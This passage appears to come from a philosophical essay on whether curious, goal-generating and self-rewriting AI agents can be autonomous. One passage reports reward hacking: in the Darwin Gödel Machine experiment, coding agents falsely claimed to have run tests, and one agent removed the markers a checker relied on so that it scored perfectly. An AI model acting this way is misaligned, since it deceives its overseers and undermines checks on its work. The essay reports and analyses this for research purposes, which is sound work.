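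The best answer to Totschnig, based on a footnote in Bostrom's paper, concerns the other premise. An agent whose concepts change may need to translate its goal into the new ones. If the agent in the room learns that blocks are made of atoms, it can still tell a tower from a heap. An agent that wants to preserve its goal will choose the translation closest to what it pursued before. On this view, understanding the world better helps the agent pursue the same goal more effectively.

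This answer works only if one translation fits the old goal better than the others. Suppose a missionary who has devoted her life to saving souls stops believing that souls exist. She could work for people's happiness or their good character instead, and her old purpose may give her no way to decide which is closer to it. The argument for goal preservation rules out changes that are worse by the standard of the present goal, but here that standard provides no ranking. Totschnig is therefore right that a final goal can change without a failure of rationality.

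It is less clear that such a change would be autonomous. If the missionary chooses by some deeper standard, such as doing good, then that standard was her final goal all along and it has not changed. If she picks at random or falls back on habit, her goal has changed but she has not judged it. Totschnig needs an agent that can not only interpret its final goal but also step back and ask whether it has reason to keep it, which is close to one of the five conditions for self-legislation.

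People may be examples of agents that revise their own motives. Bostrom describes someone who does not currently like children but decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares in that way, so that her present values recommend the change. This could be true of some parents, but it is hard to show that it must be true of all. Bostrom also says that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are.

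Segerdahl objects that Totschnig projects a human self-image onto machines by expecting them to reconsider their goals as people do. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that they would, arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so an agent could understand the world extremely well and never question its final goal. Totschnig can accept this, because he claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible. He gives no reason to think that greater intelligence alone would produce one.

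### Learning what to reward

Researchers have built systems that change their rewards, although an outer program usually makes the changes. Singh and colleagues had looked for useful rewards by testing thousands of candidates. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues represented the reward as a neural network and improved it gradually. In each simulated lifetime, an agent learns only from this intrinsic reward. The outer program adjusts the network to increase how much task reward agents collect over a lifetime:

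$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta} \, \mathbb{E}[G(\eta)]$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the settings of the reward network, and $G(\eta)$ is the total task reward that an agent collects when it learns from this network.

In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in one place during each lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Something like curiosity emerged because it helped agents collect task reward, though nobody had written a formula for it.

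Ferran Alet, Martin Schneider and colleagues searched for short programs that make an agent curious in *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms* (2020). Each program combined parts such as neural networks and stores of past experience, and computed an intrinsic reward. They scored each program by how many different squares of a grid world an agent visited when it learned from that reward. The search found two new curiosity algorithms, which matched or outperformed published methods in other simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and controlling a four-legged walker.

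In both projects the drive changes, but the agent that acts on it does not control how. The researchers decide what a good drive should achieve, and the search finds one that achieves it.

### Programs that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which agents do edit themselves. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that allows a language model to read and edit files and run commands. The language model itself never changes. The system then repeats a cycle:

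1. It selects an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores.
2. That agent examines a problem it failed to solve and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The edited copy attempts a set of programming problems.
4. The copy joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

Like Schmidhuber's POWERPLAY, the system tests a change before accepting it. It also keeps weaker agents, because a change that looks unpromising may lead to a better one later.

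Over 80 cycles, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents improved their methods, for instance by giving themselves more precise editing tools and by producing several solutions and comparing them. They could not edit the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive.

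The researchers also tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had not run. They detected false claims with a checker that relied on special markers in the agents' records. The researchers had told the agents to leave the markers alone, but one agent removed them, so the checker found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score.

The agent corrupted the evidence its scoring rule relied on but left the rule in place, so its final goal did not change. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not exclude such behaviour. A chess program that protects its utility function could still alter the chessboard software to report wins.

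*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two related systems, one from before the Darwin Gödel Machine and one from after. The earlier system, Gödel Agent, changes its own code while running. The later one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because an agent that scores well may not produce better successors.

*Hyperagents* (2026) identifies a limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gets better at improving itself because it does so by programming, the same skill its task requires. An agent that learned to mark essays more fairly would not become better at editing its own code as a result. A hyperagent therefore combines, in one program, a task agent that does the assigned work and a meta agent that writes the next version of both. The meta agent could, for example, start recording which earlier edits had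 helped.

The more of itself a system can edit, the harder it is to ensure that its edits are still improvements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, calls this a paradox of open-ended approaches. A bad change to the meta agent can affect every later version, and researchers need a measure outside the edited program to detect it. Hyperagents can change how they look for improvements, but what counts as an improvement still depends on the task they receive.

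| System | What can change | What decides whether a change is good |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software, including the utility function | The utility function in force before the change |
| Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards | The intrinsic reward | Task reward over a lifetime |
| Alet and colleagues' curiosity programs | The program that computes the intrinsic reward | The number of squares visited |
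| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Scores on programming problems |
| Hyperagents | The code for doing the task and for writing new versions | Performance on the assigned task |

In all these systems, the designer still supplies the first standard for judging changes, and a later standard can replace it only if the replacement meets that first standard.

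## Whether a designed drive makes the goals the designer's

Since even a self-rewriting agent starts from a standard somebody else wrote, one could conclude that the designer has imposed everything it goes on to pursue. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent adopts each goal because the goal scores well on its drive.
2. The designer fixed the drive.
3. If an agent adopts a goal only to serve a standard fixed from outside, the goal is heteronomous.
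4. Therefore all the agent's goals are heteronomous.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is roughly true. CURIOUS picks some of its goals at random, but choosing goals at random doesn't make an agent any more self-governing than choosing them by a formula.

Premise 1 does not quite connect with premise 3. In CURIOUS, learning progress may lead the agent to choose stacking cubes, but training rewards it for stacking them, not for making progress. The drive explains why the agent has the goal, but the agent does not pursue the goal in order to serve the drive. Natural selection may similarly explain why fathers love their children, but a father who comforts his daughter isn't doing it to spread his genes. As stated, the argument covers only an agent whose final goal is the drive itself. To cover CURIOUS, premise 3 would have to say that a goal is heteronomous whenever an outside standard selected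 it, which would make the father's goal heteronomous too.

Premise 2 holds for formulas such as learning progress, but less clearly for language models, because nobody decided exactly what they would find interesting. Even a drive that an engineer wrote by hand can produce goals the engineer does not want, such as endless pictures of static. So a designed drive does not make the goals the designer's in the ordinary sense, though it might still prevent them from being the agent's own.

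Premise 3 uses "outside" in a different sense from Kant. Nobody designed the heiress's inclinations, but Kant would still call her will heteronomous, because her principle binds her only because of what she wants. A woman whose parents taught her to be honest can still be autonomous if she comes to act honestly because honesty is fit to be a law. Anyone who thinks having a designer is what matters needs a further argument.

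### Evolution, first motives and open content

A familiar reply is that evolution fixed human drives too. Nobody chose to feel hunger or curiosity, and the reward functions that Singh and colleagues found by imitating natural selection included something like play. If goals are heteronomous because an outside standard selected them, people's goals are heteronomous as well. The best answer is that an engineer has plans and may have built the agent to carry them out, whereas evolution has no plans, so a couple who decide not to have children are not disobeying it.

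Another reply is that no agent could choose its first motive. The philosopher Galen Strawson makes a similar point with his Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. He argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, but that to be truly morally responsible for her actions, a person would have to be the cause of herself, at least in certain crucial mental respects. Therefore, he concludes, nobody is truly morally responsible.

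The Information Philosopher's *free will* explains the demand for self-creation this way: people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be truly responsible for their actions they would have to be responsible for the way they are. Suppose a woman decides to become more patient because she wants to be kind. If she also chose to want that, she had an earlier motive for choosing it, and sooner or later she reaches a motive she did not choose. Strawson holds that it makes no difference whether the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future (determinism). A chance event in her brain would not be her choice either.

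Strawson writes about praise and blame, but the same regress arises if self-government requires an agent to choose its most basic standard. Critics reject this demand. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common-sense ideas about responsibility partly support it and partly contradict it. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, discusses a related condition, that an agent must contribute something to her action that nothing independent of her was ever enough to produce. He thinks this condition could be true, but says it only expresses the intuition that determinism excludes freedom, so it cannot help prove that intuition.

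A defender of the heteronomy argument could agree with Strawson that no agent meets the demand to have made itself, but then having a designer would make no difference. To single out designed agents, the defender needs the weaker demand that nobody else made the agent to serve the maker's ends.

A third reply is that a drive such as learning progress leaves the content of the agent's goals open. *DREAM Architecture* (2020), which describes a learning system for robots, defines open-ended learning partly as the ability to learn a task when the designer knows neither the task nor the domain. Identical agents can also diverge, as the thirteen on the island did. But a designer can leave the goals open and still set the standard for choosing them. If a restaurant owner tells the cooks at her two branches to serve whatever sells best, one may end up making dumplings and the other curries. Both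 cooks are applying her standard, even though she chose neither dish.

### Diana and Professor Plum

Two thought experiments from the free-will debate test whether having a designer matters. The first comes from Alfred Mele. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes it. In a deterministic universe, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she can work out what a given zygote will grow into. She creates one in Mary, and it develops into Ernie. Thirty years later, after careful thought, Ernie does what Diana planned.

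Many people will think that Ernie is not responsible for this. He differs from Bernie only in that Bernie's zygote came about in the ordinary way. If that difference doesn't matter, Bernie is not responsible either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases. In each of them, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
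|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists who created him produce his every state, moment by moment |
| 2 | Neuroscientists who created him programmed him in advance to be selfish much of the time |
| 3 | His home and community trained him to be like this when he was too young to prevent it |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe |

In every case, Plum meets the conditions for freedom proposed by leading compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can coexist. In McKenna's summary, Plum acts in character and without irresistible desires, identifies with the desire he acts on, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and is generally able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in case 1. He then argues that no case differs from the next in any relevant way, so Plum is not responsible in case 4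 either. He attributes this to causes beyond Plum's control, which determined the decision in all four cases.

An autotelic agent most resembles Plum in case 2, because its designers give it a lasting tendency and can then leave it alone.

One response is to accept that a designed agent can be free and responsible. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, Harry Frankfurt says it is irrelevant whether natural forces or other people's deliberate designs gave someone her character. McKenna defends a more cautious version by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In case 4, Plum has grown up normally and can feel remorse, resentment and pride. Someone with no settled view about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person has no decisive reason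 to deny that Plum is responsible in case 1 either.

McKenna claims only that it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility in case 1. He grants that Pereboom's order of the cases also carries some weight, so the two sides are close to a draw. He advises compatibilists not to look for a difference between Plum and ordinary people, because Pereboom can usually rewrite the case to remove it.

McKenna's reply gives little reason to think that the agent in the room with the blocks is free, because his defence of Plum depends on Plum's moral education and feelings, and the agent has neither. If he is right, having a designer does not by itself prevent an agent from being free, but the agent would still need to meet the other requirements for freedom.

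The debate is also about responsibility, which may not require autonomy. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* reports John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people who hesitate to blame manipulated agents are really noticing that those agents lack autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. On that view, Ernie could deserve blame without governing himself.

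### How a designer differs from evolution

Other philosophers think Diana's involvement does matter. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the premise that Ernie and an ordinary person are relevantly alike. Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person deliberately got the other to intend it. If a view like this is right, a designer's purposes could threaten self-government in a way that evolution does not.

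But some cases suggest that the purpose is not what matters. De Marco and Cyr discuss Sally, a gentle woman whose values psychologists replace overnight with a killer's so that she will murder a neighbour. Suppose the psychologists had wanted her to bake him a pie, but botched the procedure and gave her the killer's values by mistake. Sally would seem no more responsible for the murder, even though nobody intended it. Natalie also seems no more responsible, and her values change in much the same way because of an electromagnetic storm.

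Sally and Natalie both lost the values they had. Ernie never had any other values, and neither does an autotelic agent when engineers first switch it on, so the objection to designing them has to rest on the designer's purpose. It is hard to see why that purpose should matter. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer's reply to Mele, an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. Similarly, a girl whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can still love farming for its own sake.

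Mickelson, in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), offers another explanation for why Ernie isn't free, which is that he did not create himself in the way freedom requires. Bernie didn't either, so this explanation leads back to the Basic Argument. Mele has since dropped from his conclusion the claim that determinism is what rules out free will.

Designers may also foresee what their creations will do. Todd argues in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* that Diana would worry about how Ernie will use his free will if she had given him any, so her calm shows that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. Engineers seldom have such foresight. The researchers who built the island, for example, did not foresee the mid-jump throws. But a designer's ignorance does not make an agent self-governing, just as the psychologists' failure to foresee the murder would not make Sally's new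 values her own.

A more important difference is that an engineer can watch what an agent does, change its drive and restart it, whereas evolution cannot correct an individual who strays. De Marco and Cyr discuss a similar idea from Gideon Yaffe. He argues that a manipulator who would put a straying victim back on course leaves her with fewer possible lives than bad luck would, because someone shaped in the same way by bad luck could still drift into a different life.

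De Marco and Cyr object that this power alone cannot remove responsibility if nobody uses it. In an example based on Frankfurt's work, a neuroscientist monitors a man and is ready to make him choose a certain option, but the man chooses it on his own and seems responsible for his choice. Similarly, an editor whose proprietor could overrule her lacks security, but she can follow her own judgement about what to print as long as he leaves her alone. If he steps in whenever he dislikes a story, what the newspaper prints depends on his judgement. An engineer who adjusts an agent's drive whenever its goals displease him governs it from outside in much the same way.

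### Robots that take their purposes from people

Engineers who build open-ended robots often want this kind of control. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) worry that a curious robot might search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. They use "purpose" for what designers and users want from the robot, and "desire" for the robot's internal version of that purpose. A desire can apply in many settings, and its particular goals depend on the setting. If a user wants fruit sorted into containers, the goal might be to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate in one kitchen, and bananas in a basket in another.

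A desire that the robot learns from a user is a mission, and one that the designer builds in is a need. Needs include keeping the battery charged and gathering information, so curiosity can be one of them. Baldassarre and colleagues compare needs to the motives that evolution gave animals, but also say that a need can be seen as a purpose of the designer's. Their formula for successful exploration makes its connection to human purposes explicit:

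$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s,g,\theta)}\, R(g)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the settings of the robot's controller, $\pi$ is its policy, $g$ is a goal drawn from those possible in its surroundings, and $R(g)$ measures how well the robot performs on that goal. The robot explores without an assigned task, but its learning counts as good only if it prepares the robot for tasks people might assign later.

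*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot whose user can state a purpose aloud. A language model identifies the relevant objects in view, and the program steers the robot's exploration towards them. If a user asks it to sort fruit, the robot should practise with fruit and containers and spend less time on other objects.

For these robots, premise 2 is a design requirement, because people set the purposes and intend to keep setting them. But Baldassarre and colleagues list matching desires to purposes as an unsolved problem. A robot with a mismatched desire would pursue something nobody wanted, so designers who build in a need may still fail to give the robot their purpose.

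### Synthetic teleology

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that a designer's intentions start an agent off but cannot fully determine where its goals end up. It uses "synthetic teleology" for an engineered ability to represent, pursue and revise goals through repeated self-evaluation. The central formula is a rule for updating the goal $G$ at each step $t$:

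$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, S_t, \Delta_t, E_t)$$

$S$ is what the agent senses, $\Delta$ is the mismatch between this and the goal, and $E$ covers constraints such as safety rules and budgets. In the paper's example, an agent sets out to survey research on agentic AI in finance but finds few papers, so it changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a section on finance. On this account, an agent has its "own objective" if internal feedback rather than direct command governs whether it keeps, revises or abandons the goal.

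This is a useful description of goal revision, but it does not answer the heteronomy argument. Designers supply the update rule $f$ and the method of evaluation, and the paper itself calls for human-specified requirements to constrain the updates. The agent in the example revises its goal much as a research assistant would, to give the client the closest available thing to what he asked for. The paper also compares an agent's own objective to a setpoint in control theory. A heating system that lowered its target temperature whenever the house was empty would arguably have its own objective in this sense. Internal regulation shows how the target changes, but not whether the system has any reason of its own to follow it.

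### The version that survives

The original argument gives too much weight to where a drive came from. A stronger version leaves out the designer:

1. The agent adopts each goal because the goal scores well on its drive.
2. The agent cannot ask whether the drive gives it a good reason to adopt the goal, or reject the goal if it does not.
3. If an agent can neither question a standard nor decline to follow it, the standard's authority does not come from the agent's own reasoning.
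4. Therefore the agent's goals are heteronomous.

This version applies whether an engineer, evolution or a storm produced the drive. It requires only that someone can assess the motives she finds in herself, not that she chose the first one. People can often do this with their curiosity, and nothing in the argument rules out a designed agent doing it too. CURIOUS can't, because nothing in its program can evaluate its formula. The designer matters only if they keep adjusting the drive to get the goals they want, because their current wishes then govern the agent.

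Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. Velleman holds that agents cannot give up the aim of making sense to themselves, but he counts that aim as part of what makes them agents. A defender of the argument would have to explain why a drive for learning progress is different.

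## Whether a goal-generating agent gives itself the law

Self-legislation has five conditions. An agent must set ends, represent the principle it acts on, be able to refrain from acting on a drive and ask for a reason, be able to count its own act as a breach of that principle, and take the principle to bind anyone in the same position. CURIOUS does not meet the third condition because it cannot ask whether learning progress is a good reason to practise stacking.

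Writers on AI sometimes treat meeting the first condition as meeting all five. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) follows Totschnig in describing autonomy as the ability to decide one's goal of action, and links this to the Greek for giving oneself the law. But the heiress decides all her own goals and still lives by her inclinations. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, by contrast, distinguishes systems that can keep going by themselves from agents that govern their behaviour with self-made rules, which it calls a very advanced form of autonomy.

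### Five kinds of system

The table applies the conditions to one example of each kind. "Not shown" means the system can produce text that looks relevant, but no experiment has established what process produces it.

| System | Sets ends | Represents its principle | Can question its drive | Can count its act as a breach | Takes its principle to bind anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious robot (the robot dog) | No | No | No | No | No |
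| Agent sampling goals (CURIOUS) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model proposer (Voyager) | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Agent left without a task (on the island) | Yes | Partly | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown |
| Self-rewriting agent (the Gödel machine, so far only a design) | Yes | Yes | Only by the drive's own standard | No | No |

The robot dog sets no ends because it predicts how much it will learn without representing an outcome to bring about. An engineer can test whether an agent has an end by changing only its goal halfway through an attempt. If the engineer moves the target to the right while CURIOUS is pushing a cube to the left, a well-trained arm will change direction. The ELLM agent that received rewards for goals it could not read would fail this test because it had no goal to change.

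Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what a system's outputs are useful for. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that a system may reasonably count as acting for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to search ahead. Such a system might foresee that a tower will fall if the small block goes at the bottom, and so start with the large one. CURIOUS learns a policy directly and does not search ahead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even systems without such a model can have intentions, just as people act intentionally without planning. On either view, the agent has reasons only for how it pursues a goal, such as which block to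 place first, and not for whether the goal is worth pursuing.

The second condition separates CURIOUS from Voyager. In CURIOUS, the formula that picks goals is part of the program, and the network that moves the arm never receives it. Voyager's instruction to discover diverse things is a sentence in GPT-4's prompt. Researchers can test whether an agent acts on such a sentence by changing it and seeing whether the agent's choices change. Nachkov and colleagues' agent explored its files only when the prompt told it to be curious, so the sentence had some effect. On the island, removing the description of a curious character made no clear difference, which suggests that the agents were acting on something else, probably a tendency from the model's training. If so, an agent's statement of the principle it acts on could be wrong.

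The Gödel machine fully represents its principle, because its axioms include its utility function. But it can evaluate that function only by the function's own criteria. An agent can therefore fully meet the second condition without meeting the third.

An agent that is given no task may still have little to decide. The program in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts a session when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent gets no explicit task and chooses its work from built-in patrol and self-improvement routines, under a policy that forbids payments and publishing. This is closer to sampling goals from a list than to what the island agents did.

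### The cancelled record

The hardest entry in the table is the island agent that cancelled its juggling record and tried again under stricter rules. A golfer does something similar when she calls a penalty on herself because her ball moved, though nobody else saw it. A sceptic would say that the model was trained on many accounts of honest people correcting themselves and produced another one.

The agent described a correction and also made a new attempt under new rules, but it could have done this because its instructions told it to correct false beliefs immediately. Whether it would keep to the standard without that instruction matters more than who wrote the instruction, since the golfer did not write the rules of golf either. Researchers could delete the line, or replace it with one telling the agent to keep every record it has set. If the agent still cancelled the false record, or objected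 to the new line, that would count in favour of the fourth condition, while keeping the record without comment would count against it. Researchers could also give the agent more to lose by being honest, since the golfer loses a stroke but the juggler lost only a record that nobody else was keeping.

The agent may also have been correcting a mistake rather than recognising that it had broken a rule. Someone who misreads a thermometer and later corrects the figure has not broken a rule. The stricter rules came after the juggling, so the first attempt did not break them. Better evidence would be an attempt in which the agent broke the stricter rules, could have counted the result anyway, and disqualified itself.

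An agent must be able to break a rule before it can count anything as a breach. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that a robot could be a genuine moral agent only if it could behave immorally, because otherwise the moral law would not appear to it as something it ought to obey. CURIOUS cannot depart from its formula. The coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did break a rule when it removed the markers the researchers had told it to leave alone, but that does not show that it recognised a breach.

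Evidence for the third condition is just as hard to get from what agents write. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), language-model agents without a task never asked for more capabilities and expressed no dissatisfaction with their tools. This doesn't show whether they considered their situation and accepted it or never considered it at all. Asking other models to decide is unlikely to help, because models gave conflicting ratings to identical histories when they assessed whether the agents had any experience.

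An experiment could instead test whether a reason stops an agent from acting on its drive. Suppose an island agent is about to take a cube for a new tower. Researchers restart it many times from that moment, telling it in half the runs that the cube supports another agent's monument, and in the other half that the cube is blue. An agent that stops equally often whatever it is told fails the test. An agent that leaves the cube alone only when told about the monument is responding to a reason, but it could still be acting out of a habit of deferring to others. The researchers would therefore also need to try other reasons, including some against building towers at all.

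### Machines that test maxims

Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a maxim looks like something a computer could run. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) points out that computers handle rules well and that the test offers a procedure one can formalise. He considers three versions, in which the machine could look for contradictions by deduction, use commonsense reasoning that lets new information overturn an earlier conclusion, or check how well a maxim fits with what it already accepts, much as people revise their beliefs.

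The false promise shows why deduction alone is not enough. "I will promise falsely when I need money" leads to a contradiction only when one adds that people stop lending to those whose promises are worthless, and somebody has to give the machine that fact. *Deontological Machine Ethics* mentions, as one challenge for rule-based machines, that their inferences may be non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

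Later work has made the universal-law test more precise. Lavanya Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, expressed it in a logic of obligations that depend on circumstances, implemented it in the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL, and tested whether the results had the properties philosophers expect of Kantian ethics. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) evaluates an action together with its purpose, as Kant did, so it treats borrowing money to pay for medicine and borrowing it to ruin the lender as different cases. The paper argues that earlier machines lack autonomy because they cannot criticise their moral axioms, but its own machine cannot criticise the universal-law test, which it is given as an axiom. Kant's lawgiver cannot repeal the moral law either, but he is supposed to recognise why it binds him.

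A machine can apply a universal rule without taking itself to be bound by it. For example, tax software applies the same rules to everyone but is not itself a taxpayer. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu accepts this limit and argues that people can use Kant's test to write and check the maxims that guide AI systems, even if those systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense.

An engineer could also add the test to a goal generator. If the agent proposed to take blocks from someone else's tower, the test might reject the goal because nobody could build anything if everyone did the same. On its own, this would be another filter chosen by the designer, like POET's limits on difficulty. Evidence for the fifth condition would have to come from cases where the rule goes against the agent. Suppose two agents hold juggling records with the same flaw. If one cancels the other's record and keeps its own,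 it does not treat the rule as binding on everyone. The evidence is better if it cancels both records even when the other agent says it doesn't care about honest records.

### Kantian objections

In Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dieter Schönecker accepts that it seems possible for a machine to run Kant's test. He denies that the machine would have practical reason, which he describes as the power to know and will the good. He argues, among other things, that morality requires a will independent of natural causes, whereas the laws of physics determine what a computer does. Randomness in the hardware would not give the computer a free will, because a free will acts according to a law rather than by chance.

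This argument needs another premise. Kant thinks people are free only because they have a side outside the chain of natural causes, and physics cannot show that a computer lacks such a side or that a person has one.

Schönecker puts more weight on feeling. In his reading of Kant, people use reason to work out what the moral law requires, but they know that it binds them only through a feeling of respect. He argues that understanding how something works is not enough to know what a feeling is like. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who has learned every scientific fact about colour in a black-and-white room and still learns something new when she first sees red. Schönecker holds that computers have no feelings, so they cannot know the moral law as a command. A computer could act as duty requires, like a shopkeeper who gives the right change because it is good for business,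 but not from duty.

Schönecker himself raises two difficulties. The first is that a perfectly good being, such as God, would will the good without needing a feeling of respect. He replies that such a being at least has a will, while a computer has none because its states are not about anything, though he acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. The second is that if feeling evolved out of matter, it might also arise in a computer. He thinks this is possible but very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with a single living cell. This part of his case is weak, because he doesn't say how much complexity feeling requires or why a cell's kind of complexity is the relevant one. Other readers of Kant also reject his starting point. They hold that people know through reason that the law binds them, and that respect is the effect of this knowledge on their feelings.

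In another chapter of the book, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker call the prospects of robots becoming Kantian moral agents "bleak", and argue that it is permissible to prevent it. White explains in *Autonomous Reboot* that machine ethicists want machines that behave perfectly, but a Kantian agent must be free as well as rational. Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that creating such agents would itself violate Kant's ethics, because their makers would be treating them merely as means. His objection gives engineers a moral reason not to build a self-legislating machine, but it does not show that building one is impossible.

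Unlike Schönecker, *Artificial Persons* (2026) holds that an AI system without feelings would still exercise rational autonomy if it had ends it could "articulate, defend, and revise on reasonable grounds". This standard is close to the third condition, and an experiment could test whether a system's defence of an end affects what it does. But the heiress can also defend and revise her choice of the cello, so the standard does not require a law that binds everyone.

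In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021), the philosopher Paul Formosa explains why people so easily confuse machine autonomy with human autonomy. He defines machine autonomy as following a complex algorithm in response to the surroundings without human input at the time. It increases with the range of situations a machine can handle. Human autonomy also depends on the range of choices people can make for themselves, but it requires abilities such as reflecting critically on one's values, imagining being different and trusting one's own judgement. The values a person acts on must also be their own. Setting ends is only one of the abilities Formosa lists, so an agent could set thousands of goals and still lack most of what human autonomy requires. He leaves open whether robots could ever be persons.

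### What Korsgaard and Velleman must say

Neither Korsgaard nor Velleman relies on a will outside the chain of causes, so neither can rule out a self-governing machine just because its hardware obeys the laws of physics. They would still disagree about what a machine needs to govern itself.

Korsgaard's view requires the agent to step back from its drive. CURIOUS usually picks the kind of goal on which it measures the most progress, much as a person who fails to act as a whole follows the strongest impulse. An island agent can at least write down the question of whether to go on building, and then answer it. For Korsgaard, the answer would have to determine what the agent does next and what it does in similar situations later. This is difficult for an agent whose conversation starts afresh every hour, because only its files carry a decision forward. In Korsgaard's terms, the agent that Nachkov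 and colleagues built failed to unify itself over time when it lost track of a user's request for novelty after one run. If an agent wrote a rule into its own file and followed it even when it would rather have done something else, that would be better evidence of unity than a thoughtful paragraph.

Velleman cannot object to a built-in drive as such, because he thinks all agency depends on a standing aim that nobody chooses. But he thinks this aim must be to make sense to oneself, and learning progress is a different aim. The robot dog tries to get better at predicting its toys, and nothing in that aim discourages behaviour that makes no sense in light of its past.

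An engineer could try to build the right kind of drive by having an agent predict its next action from a record of what it has done, and rewarding it when the action matches the prediction. With no other motive, the agent would probably learn to stand still, because that is the easiest behavior to predict. Velleman's theory avoids this result because the aim he describes only regulates other motives. Learning progress could make the agent want to build or explore, and the drive for self-understanding would help determine which it did.

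Language models may already have something similar, because they learn to continue a text in a way that makes sense given what came before. When the picture-making agent on the island read through its earlier pictures and made another, its choice fitted its past. But the model may only be producing what would seem plausible to a reader. Researchers could test this by inserting into the agent's log an action that fits nothing else it has done. Velleman's man on Fifth Avenue stops when he cannot explain why he is there, and an agent that aimed to understand itself should also stop and investigate. If it invented a reason and carried on, that would be evidence that it lacks this aim, though not conclusive evidence, since people also invent reasons for what they do.

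### A drive that someone can delete

Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that supposedly defines agency, who asks why it should care about that aim. The usual reply is that asking for reasons is already an exercise of agency, so nobody can ask from outside it. This reply does not extend to a drive that is only a line in a file, because the line could be deleted and the system could still be an agent.

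*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposed and tested its own hypotheses. The developers corrected its faults almost entirely by editing its instructions, without changing the model. Most of its early hypotheses were small changes to settings, but the kinds of hypothesis changed noticeably after the developers told it to cite a paper for each one or label it as its own extrapolation. The agent became cautious after its first bold idea failed, and the developers report that it would have stayed cautious without outside prompting. It could pursue a line of research for a long time, but the developers had to change its preferences.

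Suppose such an agent can edit its own instructions and asks whether to keep the line telling it to be curious. If it answers that the line leads to more discoveries, it is assuming the value that the line tells it to pursue. If it answers that discoveries help people, helping people is its more basic standard, and it can question that too. The question of why to be an agent may have no practical consequences for a human being, but this agent has to keep the line or delete it, and its decision will affect what it does the next day.

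Constitutivism suggests testing whether a drive needs further justification by removing it and seeing whether an agent is left. The island agents stayed active without the description of a curious character, and CURIOUS still learns if it chooses its goals at random, so neither drive is essential to being an agent. This answers the objection that learning progress might be as legitimate a starting point as Velleman's aim. An agent can lose its interest in learning progress and still pursue goals, but Velleman would say that if it lost every tendency to act in ways that made sense to it, no agent would remain to ask for a reason.

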